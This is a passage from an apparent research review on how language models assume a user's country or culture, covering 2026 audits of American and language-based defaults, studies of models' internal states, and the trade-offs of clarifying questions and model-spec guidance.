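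In *SITUATED QA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) removed the place names from existing questions and asked people to supply the right answers for several places. One system of the time, which looked up its answers in Wikipedia, gave the correct answer for the United States on 24% of 42 questions, for India on 10% of 20, and for rarely mentioned places on 3% of 240. Zhang and Choi concluded that such systems answered as if the question came from the United States or India, though the Indian figure rests on two correct answers.

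Later studies of chatbots have had similar results. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) found signs that models' default replies to vague requests lean towards WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) settings. When models rated everyday norms with no country named, most gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Audits from 2026 cover more languages and measure the default in more detail.

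### American answers in other languages

*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 44 questions without naming a country. The questions covered matters such as the drinking age, the emergency number and the first president. Annotators translated them into 12 languages and supplied the correct answers for 49 combinations of language and country.

In the 11 languages other than English, 50% of replies included the American answer. Some of these matches were coincidences, such as the drinking age, which is 21 in both Indonesia and the United States in the researchers' data. If models had given the answer for a random country where people speak the language, 26% of answers would have matched the American one. The actual rate was 24 percentage points higher on average, with the gap ranging from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 points for Grok 4. Models that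 often gave no definite answer scored lower as a result, so this range partly reflects how often each model gave one.

Apart from the coincidences, the American content took several forms:

| What the reply did | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Added the American answer to a correct local one | A question in Korean about "my" telephone country code got the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan | 17.5% |
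| Chose the answer that matches the American one, where countries sharing the language differ | A question in Spanish about the emergency number got 911, which works in Mexico but is not Spain's number | 8.7% |
| Gave the American answer instead of a local one | A question in French about when the constitution was signed got 17 September 1787 | 6.5% |
| Used the United States as a comparison | A question in Spanish about verb forms got an answer for Spanish, with English for contrast | 1.4% |

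An extra American answer clutters a reply, but a user in Seoul can still find the Korean code. Replies that replaced the local answer are better evidence of a parochial prior, and they made up 6.5% of replies, well below the headline figure of 50%. The 26% baseline is also valid only if each reply gives one answer. Replies that list several countries have more chances to include the United States, which accounts for part of the excess over the baseline. The scoring did not count other foreign answers, such as the Japanese code in the Korean example.

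Post-training seems to lengthen models' lists of answers. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared models that had only been pretrained with versions that developers had then trained to follow instructions. In every model family, the instruction-trained version gave more American answers and more answers per question, and the two increases were closely correlated (.95). But instruction training also tended to reduce favouritism among countries that share a language. Models that list several answers neglect small countries less, and they also tend to include the United States.

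The models still favoured some countries. In French, their answers fit France too often and Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo too rarely. In English, they overrepresented the United States and underrepresented South Africa, Australia and New Zealand.

Models still gave some American answers when the country was named. Among models that then answered more than 70% of questions correctly, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of American answers among their mistakes. They also made fewer mistakes, so they did not necessarily give American answers more often.

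### Whose laws and benefits

Answering a tax or employment question with the wrong country's rules can be costly. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, cite a Canadian business magazine's report of accountants correcting AI-generated advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians. To measure such assumptions, they gave 60 short topics, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in English and Chinese to four models from American companies and three from Chinese companies. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 replies and recorded whose rules each one described.

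The models received either no added instructions, a request to be helpful and concise, or an instruction to give only their single best answer. These are the results for the first and last of these, averaged over all seven models:

| Whose rules the reply described | English, no added instructions | English, single answer | Chinese, no added instructions | Chinese, single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
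| United States | 24% | 75% | 1% | 2% |
| China | 4% | 1% | 51% | 53% |
| Another single country or region | 1% | 16% | 0% | 1% |
| Several countries | 46% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| None in particular | 25% | 8% | 35% | 43% |

Without added instructions, most English replies compared countries or kept to general principles, which is sensible when nobody has mentioned a place. Demanding a single answer tripled the share that described American rules to 75%, but that is an unusual instruction, and asking for a direct and concise answer left the share at about 25%. The 75% figure is therefore a good measure of which country models choose when they have to choose one, but it overstates how often an ordinary reply in English assumes the United States.

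Even without that pressure, about half of the replies in Chinese described China's rules, so under ordinary conditions the Chinese default was stronger than the American one. All seven models leaned towards the United States in English and towards China in Chinese, so the language of the question mattered more than where the developer was based. Even the four American models described American rules in fewer than 1% of their replies in Chinese.

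The Chinese prompts contained other cues, including simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and terms that are standard in mainland law, such as the one for administrative reconsideration. Someone writing from Taipei in traditional characters might get different answers. Providers may also add hidden instructions about a user's location, so the results describe the services as people use them and not necessarily what the models learned in training.

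### Forced choices between 12 places

Laws and telephone codes reveal little about everyday customs. For *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) adapted 304 questions about food, family and leisure from the BLEnD benchmark. They removed the country from each question and offered the models four answers, each typical of a different place, without naming the places. For "What do people usually have for breakfast?", the options were eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom).

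Six models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, answered in English. After adjusting for how often each place's answers appeared, a model with no preference would choose each of the 12 places about 8% of the time. On average, the models chose British answers 18% of the time and American ones 17%. They chose Chinese and South Korean answers about 10% of the time each, and Ethiopian and Northern Nigerian ones 3% each. Since British answers did at least as well as American ones, the models seem to favor the best-documented English-speaking countries rather than the United States in particular.

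The labels make some choices hard to interpret. Porridge counts as West Javanese in the breakfast question, although it is also a traditional British breakfast. People eat eggs in the morning in many countries, so a model's choice of eggs may reflect worldwide habits. The format also prevents models from answering that it depends on the country, as many did in Wang and Suresh's test when they could.

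Arora and colleagues then told the models where the user was and that the user wanted a familiar local choice. The models chose that place's answer 50% to 66% of the time, except for Northern Nigeria, where they did so 41% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. Arora and colleagues conclude that such prompts widen the gap between well-documented and poorly documented cultures. The gap did widen, but the prompts still improved results for Northern Nigeria. Without a location, the models had picked the Northern Nigerian answer only about 9% of the times it was offered, judging by its 3% share.

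In another test, Arora and colleagues supplied a fact about each option, such as that eggs are a popular breakfast in the United States, without naming the user's location. The models' preferences hardly changed, which the researchers see as evidence of a deeply entrenched prior. But the facts didn't indicate where the user lived, so there was little reason for the answers to change.

### Emergency advice in six languages

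An assumption about place can also affect what a model tells someone to do. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) describes a 38-year-old with a two-week headache that painkillers do not relieve, increasingly blurred vision, morning nausea and occasional spots before the eyes. Wong wrote this description in six languages and asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, to recommend the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care. The model answered each version 30 times. Wong then repeated the test with an added sentence, in the same language, telling the model to assume the patient was in the United States.

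| Language | Emergency room recommended, no location given | With a location in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 13.3% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 0% | 46.7% |

When no location was given, the model's average severity rating was between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language, so it rated the Japanese-speaking patient about as ill as the others. When Wong had the model translate the Japanese description into English and then assess it, the emergency rate rose from 0% to 36.7%, so a misunderstanding of the Japanese is unlikely to explain the original result. When the English version placed the patient in Tokyo, the rate fell from 30% to 6.7%, and with the patient in Mumbai it fell to zero.

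Wong proposes that the model infers a country from the language and then follows that country's medical habits, such as going to a clinic first in Japan. The English results fit this explanation well. Placing an English-speaking patient in Tokyo or Mumbai lowered the rate, while placing them in the United States made little difference, as expected if the model had already assumed the patient was American. But with only 30 answers per version, the true effect of adding the American location in English could be anything from zero to an increase of more than 20 points.

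But an assumed country cannot fully explain the differences between languages. If it could, the rates should have been similar in every language once Wong placed the patient in the United States, yet they ranged from 40% in English to 96.7% in Chinese. Either language also affects the advice in some other way, or the model interprets the sentence giving the location differently in each language. The model may, for example, treat a Chinese-speaking patient in the United States as a visitor with no regular doctor there, though Wong did not test this. It is also unclear why the rate without a location was as high in Arabic as in English.

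The experiment consists of 450 answers from one model about one set of symptoms. Repeating a prompt 30 times shows how consistently the model responds to that wording, but not whether another description of the same headache would get the same advice. Native speakers and doctors did not independently check that the six versions were equivalent. Wong also had no recommendations from doctors in each country, so the study cannot show which rate is best. The symptoms could come from a tension headache or dangerous pressure inside the skull, and recommending an appointment may be reasonable where clinics see urgent cases quickly.

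The experiment shows that one sentence about location can change this model's usual recommendation for these symptoms. A user would have had trouble noticing this because the model's written reasoning did not mention location.

### Language as a cue to place

The language of a message is one of the cultural cues *c* in the formula at the start of this reference. It is better evidence of the user's country when its speakers are concentrated in one country. Japan is the only country with at least a million native speakers of Japanese, so a question in Japanese is strong evidence that the user is in Japan. French is an official language in 29 countries, so a question in French is much weaker evidence of whether the user is in Paris, Port-au-Prince or Kinshasa.

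Even a strong cue will be wrong about migrants. In Wong's experiment, a Hindi speaker in San Francisco would have been sent to the emergency room 73% of the time if the prompt gave an American location, but never if it gave no location. An English speaker living in Tokyo has the opposite problem. Wang and Suresh point out that newcomers may write in the language they find most comfortable but need the rules of their new country. They may also know little about its institutions, which makes it harder to notice that an answer describes the wrong ones.

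A migrant's customs may also differ from those of the country where they live. A Chinese student in Germany needs to know the German rules on health insurance, but may describe distress or decline an invitation according to Chinese conventions. A model that made only German assumptions would apply the right insurance rules but might misread the student. These audits mostly test models on facts and customs that depend on place, so they are better evidence of where models assume users are than of how models interpret users' behaviour.

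### Is an American default reasonable?

As in the housekeeper example, a prior is reasonable if it matches the model's users. If most people who write to an assistant in English are American, defaulting to the United States might be a good guess. Arora and colleagues, however, treat equal shares for all 12 places as the unbiased result.

Testing this defence requires knowing what share of English conversations with no other evidence of location come from the United States. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published related figures, but they cover conversations in every language. In 2025, the United States accounted for 21.6% of all Claude.ai use, more than any other country. India came second, with 5.8% in Anthropic's data for one week in November of that year.

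They still limit the American share of English use. Even if all American use was in English, Americans would account for more than half of English use only if English made up less than about 43% of use worldwide. If English made up 60%, the American share would be at most 36%. So the United States could easily be the most common country among people writing in English without being home to most of them.

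The American share could be higher among conversations that name no country, because Americans may rarely need to say where they are, while Canadians and Nigerians may have learned to. The share could also vary by topic and product, so a figure for Claude.ai might not apply to a tutoring service whose users are mostly in India.

Models' defaults do not follow population closely either. Mor-Lan and colleagues compared how strongly models favoured each country with how many people there speak the language. A straight-line relationship explained only 14% of the variation, while a logarithmic one, in which each tenfold increase in speakers adds the same amount, explained 41%. Speakers are not necessarily users, but these results give little reason to think that the defaults match who is asking. Even if they did, that would not justify giving an American answer to someone who writes in French.

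Assuming that a user is in the most common country may be the wrong choice, even when that country is known, because some mistakes do much more harm than others. One of Mor-Lan and colleagues' questions is whether it is illegal to carry pepper spray. Carrying it is generally legal in the United States, with some restrictions, but it is a prohibited weapon in the United Kingdom. In an example where all the numbers are invented, suppose 80% of the people who ask in English live where it is legal and 20% where it is not, and the harm from each reply is as follows.

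| Reply | Cost to a user where it is legal | Cost to a user where it is illegal | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is legal | 0 | 20 | 4.0 |
| It is illegal | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| It depends on the country, so where are you? | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The reply that is right for four users in five has the highest average harm, because a user who believes it in a country where pepper spray is illegal could be arrested. It would be the best of the three replies only if more than 95% of users lived where pepper spray is legal. If the question were about breakfast and the harm from a wrong guess were 2 instead of 20, assuming the most common country would have an average harm of 0.4, and asking would not be worth the trouble.

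An average error rate also doesn't show which users the errors affect. If 80% of users were American, the errors caused by assuming that everyone is American would all affect the other 20%. On questions where the answer differs between the United States and Nigeria, that assumption would be wrong every time for a user in Lagos.

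## Why a model that recognizes a culture may not act on it

An assistant can work out that a user lives in France and still give them a temperature in Fahrenheit. This is the same error as in the housekeeper example, having the right information about the user's background and not using it. Units of measurement are a good test for this error because most countries have one official system, which is so well documented that a model probably knows it.

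### Naming the country and choosing the unit

In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz built CAPRI, a set of 4,992 English conversations in which a user talks to a chatbot about a picture. Each ends with a question about the picture, such as what temperature a thermometer shows. The researchers made versions for ten countries by changing small details. A customer called James with the phone number (302) 555-0182 becomes Antoine with the number 06 12 34 56 78. They also varied how much the conversation revealed:

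| Level | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | Only the picture and the question |
| 2 | A conversation with neutral details, such as "an online platform" |
| 3 | The conversation up to the first cue |
| 4 | The conversation up to the second cue |
| 5 | The whole conversation, with both cues |
| 6 | The neutral conversation plus a statement such as "I am from France" |

In separate tasks, the models named the user's country and answered the question with a number and a unit, though only the unit of the answer was scored. After one cue, the models named the right country about 80% of the time, and after two cues they were almost always right. With no cues, they chose the right unit 30–60% of the time, since metric is the right guess for most of the countries, and this rate rose much more slowly as cues were added. Stating the country outright narrowed the gap between recognizing the country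 and choosing the right unit for every model except Llama 3.2-11B.

The prompt for the second task included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's cultural background. Few real users would add that instruction, and the gap might be larger without it.

People make this mistake too. Miao and colleagues asked people who had lived in each country to play the role of the chatbot. Participants chose the right unit 91% of the time when the cues pointed to that country, but only 75% of the time when the cues pointed to the United States. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers excluded participants who got most answers wrong.

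Letting the models reason in writing before they answered helped, and telling them to infer the user's background first helped more. That instruction nearly closed the gap in the larger models, but smaller versions of Qwen and Gemma still lagged. The researchers searched the written reasoning for an explicit link between country and unit, such as "the user is from China, so km/h". With the extra instruction, they found one in 3% of answers from the smallest Gemma model, 37% from the next and 93% from the largest. These figures are rough because the search relied on words like "so" and "therefore" and missed links phrased differently. They still suggest that the larger models could infer the unit from the country but often didn't unless prompted.

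### Defaults that seem to disagree

When the models were given only the picture and the question, they most often declined to guess the country. When they did name one, it was usually the United States. Qwen-32B named it 94% of the time, while the smaller Qwen-8B refused to guess. Yet their answers mostly used metric units, which an American would not expect. Prices were the exception, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, gave all of them in dollars.

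The country a model names therefore does not reliably predict which conventions it will follow. But these defaults can still be consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives the United States a probability of 40% and spreads the other 60% over countries that use metric units. The United States is then the most likely country and the dollar the most likely currency, but metric is still the most likely system. CAPRI recorded only each model's top answer, so it cannot show whether one such prior produces all three defaults.

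The frequency of units in web text explains some of the pattern. In one large collection, "USD" appeared about twice as often as all the other tested currencies combined. But imperial units were more common than metric ones for speed, and about as common for area, so frequency alone would not produce a general preference for metric units.

A model can default to dollars even when it has a strong cue about the country. Miao and colleagues translated some of the conversations about prices into Korean, French and Portuguese. Qwen-32B easily identified the country from the language. It still gave a price in dollars 29% of the time when it saw only the question, and 5% of the time after a full conversation.

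### Time and quantity words

Societies may differ on when "evening" begins or how many eggs count as "a few", since such words have no official definition. CAPRI includes pictures of clocks and groups of objects, which the models had to describe by choosing between words such as "afternoon" and "evening" or "some" and "most". Since there is no right answer, the researchers measured how often a model chose different words for users from different countries.

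Gemini seems to have reacted more to the presence of a cue than to the country the cue indicated, even though the answers differed more as cues accumulated. Among its answers for ten clock times, the first cue changed one from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, and the second moved the boundary between noon and afternoon for seven. A model that was adapting to Brazil and Japan would not be expected to shift its answers in the same direction for both.

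Miao and colleagues also suggest that models' defaults sometimes lean towards the developer's country. For Qwen, a Chinese model, stating that the user was Chinese changed 1.5% of the answers, and stating that the user was American changed 3.8%. But the margin of error for each country was about four points, so this is weak evidence.

### Facts left in old conversations

In CAPRI, the cues were in the same conversation as the question. An assistant that stores past conversations may have learned months earlier where a user lives. For *LUCid*, Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 1,936 questions and gave each a history of up to 500 earlier conversations. In one example, a user asks which of "our banks" has the best interest rates. The only sign that the user lives in India is an old conversation about a panel of community leaders from Bengaluru.

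Rereading a long history for every question takes a lot of computation, so many systems retrieve only a few old conversations. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. The system compares the question's embedding with those of the old conversations and passes the closest matches to the assistant. Developers often train embedding models on pairs of passages from the same document, or on questions paired with passages that answer them, so the models learn to treat texts on the same topic as relevant to each other.

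This works well for a user who wants to continue an earlier discussion of mortgages. But a user's country affects the right answer to many questions that aren't about the country, so this works badly for the Indian user. Their bank question will match a general conversation about how interest is calculated much better than one about a panel in Bengaluru.

Okite and colleagues identified 895 hard questions, which depended on the user's age, location, or religion and culture. The standard method searched 200 conversations by similarity, and its top five results included the one with the necessary fact only 0.7% of the time. Choosing five at random would have succeeded about 2.5% of the time, and the best of the five systems reached 3.2%. Systems that first summarized the conversations into notes did little better than the standard method, because they also searched by similarity.

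The standard method did worse than chance because, for each question, the researchers picked the conversation least similar to the question among those that revealed the fact, then surrounded it with irrelevant ones that were as similar to the question as possible. A real user probably mentions their country many times, sometimes in conversations closer to the topic. The test shows that similarity is a poor way to find such facts, but it doesn't measure how often real assistants miss them.

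Okite and colleagues also measured what happens after retrieval. These are averages over four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini:

| What the model received with the question | Answer suited the user's location | Answer suited the user's religion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 25% |
| The old conversation that reveals the fact | 83% | 55% |
| The fact itself | 99.7% | 99.7% |

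When there was no clue to the user's location, the models mostly assumed the United States or another Western country, as they did in the audits that named no country. When the prompt stated the location, they almost never ignored it. The errors in the middle row occurred when the location was only implied and a model had to infer it from a clue. One user had talked about the Dictionary of Canadian Biography and about volunteering "here". GPT-5.4-mini received that conversation but still answered a question about the best law school "in the country" with Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

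The religion scores are harder to interpret. The test counted a recipe for beer-battered tacos as an error because the user had once mentioned a neighbourhood mosque. Avoiding alcohol is a sensible precaution in that case, but this scoring rewards guessing someone's religious practice from a single remark.

Putting the full history of 50 conversations in the prompt raised the models' share of suitable answers across all types of question by only 2 to 15 percentage points compared with no history.

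### How an answer forms inside a model

Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone where in the process it goes wrong, so some examine its internal workings. A language model processes text through a series of layers. For every word or part of a word, it holds a long list of numbers, called its internal state, which each layer updates.

Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *CulTrace*, trained a second language model to translate these states into sentences. They feed it the state from one layer with a question such as "What is the assistant thinking about?", and repeat this for every layer. Here are the translations for a question to Llama 3.1-8B about popular snacks in South Korean shopping malls, in shortened form:

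| Layer | Translation of the internal state |
|---|---|
| 0–4 | Infinity and the nature of time |
| 8 | The cultural significance of a snack |
| 10–14 | A popular snack in Japan |
| 18 | Korean snacks, especially Korean fried chicken |
| 22 | *Hotteok*, a Korean filled pancake, which became the model's answer |

Yu and colleagues found that in three models the topic appeared first, then the culture, then the answer. In one set of questions, each about a known country, the right country first appeared in Llama's states at around layer 13 on average for China and the United States, layer 18 for Ethiopia and layer 22 for Algeria. Before that, the translations of those states often mentioned a wider region or a neighbour, such as North Africa or Morocco for Algeria. When the country appears late, the model has fewer layers left in which to find an answer. This might be one reason models do worse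 on such countries, though the order of the stages does not prove it.

The translations also repeatedly named the same wrong country, Japan for Llama and the United States for Gemma. The translating model may have introduced some of these errors, since it produced fluent sentences about infinity when the state held nothing relevant. As a check, the researchers compared the translations with the reasons the models later gave for their answers. Those reasons matched the translations better than they matched translations of states from science questions. The translations therefore contain information about the cultural question, but any single mention of Japan could still be a mistranslation.

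### False statements about a custom

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, studied what happens when a prompt contradicts what a model knows. Their benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios based on descriptions of norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model must say what the host should do with it. According to the country's profile, people there do not open gifts on receiving them. The researchers varied the information in the prompt and used two other models to judge whether each answer fitted the documented norm:

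| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1-8B | Gemma 3-12B | Qwen 3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 44% | 40% | 52% |
| Country | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| Country and a true statement of the norm | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Country and a false statement of the norm | 18% | 16% | 43% |

When the prompt named no country, the models' answers fitted the norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the United States also changed the models' internal states less than naming any other country did, so a prompt with no country left the models in much the same state as a prompt about Americans.

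Adding a false statement to the prompt, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately, cut the share of correct answers by 32 to 47 percentage points compared with naming only the country. Naming the country did not help the models detect the falsehood, and Llama and Gemma followed a false norm more often when the prompt said which country it supposedly came from. The models answered correctly only 5–8% of the time when the prompt attributed the statement to a guide to local customs, but 43–91% of the time when the user expressed doubt about it.

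A model is sometimes right to accept such a statement, because someone describing their own country often knows more than the model does, and a norm from a country profile does not hold for every family. Arif and colleagues warn that a model trained to resist false norms could dismiss a user who describes a real custom. The result is more worrying for assistants that look things up, because an outdated travel guide could override correct knowledge.

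To find out whether the knowledge was still there, the researchers used a method called attention knockout. Attention is the mechanism by which a model's state for one word draws on earlier words. They blocked the reply from drawing on the false statement and left the rest of the prompt available. They also separated the norms that a model had got right from the country alone from those it had got wrong:

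| Correct answers after a false statement | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Model had known the norm, statement available | 26% | 18% |
| Model had known the norm, statement blocked | 89% | 86% |
| Model had not known the norm, statement available | 7% | 7% |
| Model had not known the norm, statement blocked | 14% | 26% |

Blocking the false statement in every layer almost recreates the prompt that gives only the country, so the recovery on known norms is not very surprising. A more informative test blocked the statement in only four middle layers of Llama and six of Gemma, which raised correct answers on known norms to 66% and 73%, respectively. The false statement had most of its effect in those layers, and the models could still reach the right answer when it was blocked there. True statements took effect in the same layers, which suggests that the models have no separate step that checks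 a stated norm against what they know.

### Finding and strengthening features linked to a country

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed models' internal states directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which split an internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something recognizable. One for olives and olive oil was shared by Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey, and one for tea was active for 18 of the 22 countries and regions in the study.

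The researchers kept the features that best distinguished the countries and averaged their activity over statements about each country. They call the resulting profile a Cultural Embedding. When they gave Gemma 2-9B creative writing tasks that mentioned no country, 33% of its answers were closest to the United States profile and 27% to the United Kingdom profile.

The profiles can also be used to steer a model, by adding a country's distinctive features to its internal state as it writes:

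h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original state, v is the direction that separates the target country from the others, and α sets the strength of the change. Two judge models compared steered answers to prompts that named no country with ordinary answers to prompts that named one. They rated the steered answer more faithful to the culture in 48% of cases and less faithful in 24%, with the rest tied. Steered answers also contained rarer cultural details.

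Steering can bring out details that a prompt does not, so the model must have stored some of them already. How much better steering works is less certain. For each country, Khanuja and colleagues chose the lowest strength at which steering scored higher than naming the country in the prompt, which favoured steering in the later comparison. A judge might also rate a story crowded with local dishes as more faithful even if it is no more useful to a local reader.

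Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand and lost 3, but for Egypt it won 5 and lost 11. When the prompt also named Egypt, steering won 13 and lost 5. The model evidently had some relevant knowledge about Egypt, but the added features were not enough to identify the country.

### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge

A better prompt or different training may be enough for a model that has knowledge of a society but fails to use it, while a model without that knowledge needs new information. The CAPRI results are the clearest case of unused knowledge, because an instruction containing no facts about units largely corrected the larger models' choice of unit.

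Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen also favour this explanation in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026). They tested 18 open models on 270 mythological roles and figures, such as the supreme sky god in each of ten traditions. A probe of the models' internal states identified a figure's tradition 79% of the time on average. The models picked the right name from ten options 67% of the time, but produced it unaided only 26% of the time.

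The probe result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe worked on sentences that already contained the figure's name, and spelling alone was enough to identify the tradition 60% of the time. A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information. The multiple-choice score is better evidence, since guessing would give about 10%. The models had linked most of the names to the right tradition but often could not recall them, just as a person may recognize "Ukko" as Finnish without being able to name the Finnish sky god.

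Other results point to missing knowledge. In CultureLens, blocking the false statement helped little with norms the models had not already known. Even after Arif and colleagues trained the models on reference answers to nearly 6,000 scenarios, no model answered correctly more than 79% of the time when the prompt named the country but not the norm. Strict judging cannot explain many of the remaining errors, because before that training the same models were right at least 91% of the time when the prompt stated the true norm.

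Both explanations are probably right for different material. Failure to use knowledge seems to matter most for well-documented conventions, such as units, while missing knowledge seems to matter most for norms that few people have written about in detail. Compression in models' estimates of survey results could come from either. The distinction is also not sharp, since a model's knowledge may be enough for it to choose the right answer from a list but not to bring it up in conversation.

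The results of these internal studies may not apply to the leading assistants. Researchers need full access to a model to read or alter its internal states, so they used open models with roughly 1 to 34 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while the strongest models are closed. Larger models often used their knowledge better. In Chelombitko and colleagues' study, the gap between what the probe detected and what the models produced was smaller in larger models of the same family, but the smallest gap was still 26 points. Qwen, the largest model in CultureLens, resisted false statements far better than the other two, but it lost that advantage when the prompt attributed the false statement to a guide to local customs.

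## What assistants can do about it, and what each remedy costs

A wrong guess about a user does least harm when the user can see it. If tax advice begins with "assuming you live in the United States", a Canadian knows to ask again. In the headache experiment, a patient could not have seen that the advice depended on location. The risk is greater when an assistant works as an agent, booking, buying or sending things itself, because the user may discover the guess only through its consequences.

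Checking an assistant's sources may not expose a bad guess. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. They removed details such as the place or period from questions, or replaced technical terms with vague ones. The resulting reports met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. Someone in Lagos who asks how to register a company could get a guide to registering one in Delaware and find that every citation is sound.

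### What developers ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

That requires guessing, which the Spec limits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's decision. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the likely meanings where it can and ask for clarification when needed.

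Earlier versions contained similar advice. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz) lists a guideline to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. OpenAI (2025) told assistants to consider which of their actions depended on assumptions about the user's goals. Its example was an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a default that models should follow relevant social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Such a rule does not by itself settle whose norms are relevant. A model that assumed every user was American could follow American norms with no sign that it was breaking the rule.

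Another new part covers memories and other context. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, models should use what they know about a user, silently or naturally where possible, without overgeneralizing or overriding the details of a request. Silent use makes sense for facts the user has stated, but it is riskier for guesses because it hides them from the user, who is best placed to correct them.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on character and virtue, while OpenAI's document puts more on principles and rules. But an assistant with good character can still lack local knowledge, just as a kind host who doesn't know a guest's customs can take a polite refusal literally.

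These documents describe what developers aim for. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's caveat that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### When a question is worth its trouble

Asking the user is the most obvious remedy, but every question takes time and some are pointless. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without asking:

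V(a | h) = E_o[ max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o) ] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

Here h is the conversation so far, a is the question, o is the user's answer, y is what the assistant then does, and U(y) is how good that is for the user. In the simplest case, the answer removes all doubt, and the value of the question is p × L, where p is the probability that the assistant's best guess is wrong and L is the harm a wrong guess would do. The question is worth asking if p × L is greater than the trouble that asking causes.

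Suppose a user asks an assistant to decline a colleague's dinner invitation. The assistant plans a short, direct refusal, but there is a 20% chance that the colleague would find this rude and expect something softer. Asking the user which the colleague would prefer causes 1 unit of trouble. These numbers are invented.

| | Assistant shows the user a draft | Assistant sends the message itself |
|---|---|---|
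| Harm if the direct refusal is wrong | 2 | 30 |
| Expected harm without asking | 0.4 | 6 |
| Is a question worth 1 unit of trouble? | No | Yes |
| Expected harm as calculated by an assistant that puts the risk at 1% | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Would that assistant ask? | No | No |

Asking the user isn't worthwhile if they will see a draft anyway, but an assistant that sends the message itself should ask whenever the risk of being wrong is above about 3%.

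The last two rows show why asking is a weaker remedy for parochial priors than for ordinary uncertainty. An assistant that is almost sure everyone likes directness has little reason to ask, so the same mistaken prior leads it to write the rude message and stops it from asking the question that would have prevented the mistake. Developers could partly address this by requiring the assistant to check with the user before certain actions, however confident it is, but it would then ask many unnecessary questions.

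### How often assistants ask

Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *iPrefBench*, gave seven agents 130 incomplete requests on a simulated iPhone, such as booking the user's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The agents received a record of 3,051 things the user had done. Some missing details were in that record, such as which restaurant was the usual one. Others, such as the number of guests, were known only to a simulated user, who answered questions but volunteered nothing. Here are four of the seven:

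| | Tasks entirely right | Required operations completed | Details known only to the user that the agent asked about | Requests for information that obtained such a detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 48% | 92% | 44% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 79% | 24% | 77% |
| Kimi K3 | 36% | 86% | 16% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30% | 80% | 11% | 71% |

The agents operated the phone well but asked too few questions. Even the best agent asked about no more than half of the details that only the user could supply. Adding a separate clarification stage led to more questions and more successful tasks, but a larger share of the questions were unnecessary.

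Guessing sometimes worked. Kimi K3 asked about only 16% of these details but got roughly 39% of the choices that depended on them right, even though Ning and colleagues had tried to pick answers that differed from the apps' default settings. A guess is most likely to be right for users who fit the model's assumptions, so not asking probably harms mainly those who don't. The benchmark can't be used to check this, because all its tasks involve the same invented user.

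Similarly, the research agents often failed to notice that a question lacked something important, and when they did notice, they often went ahead without asking. Their searches also drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training, which is where a parochial prior would come from.

Wen and colleagues examined 176 cases in which three junior researchers added information to a question after seeing the first answer. In 45% of them, the first version lacked limits such as the time, place, population or field. The study gives no separate figure for place, and three researchers are not typical users, but location and population are among the things that people forget to mention.

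### Teaching assistants to ask, and users who cannot answer

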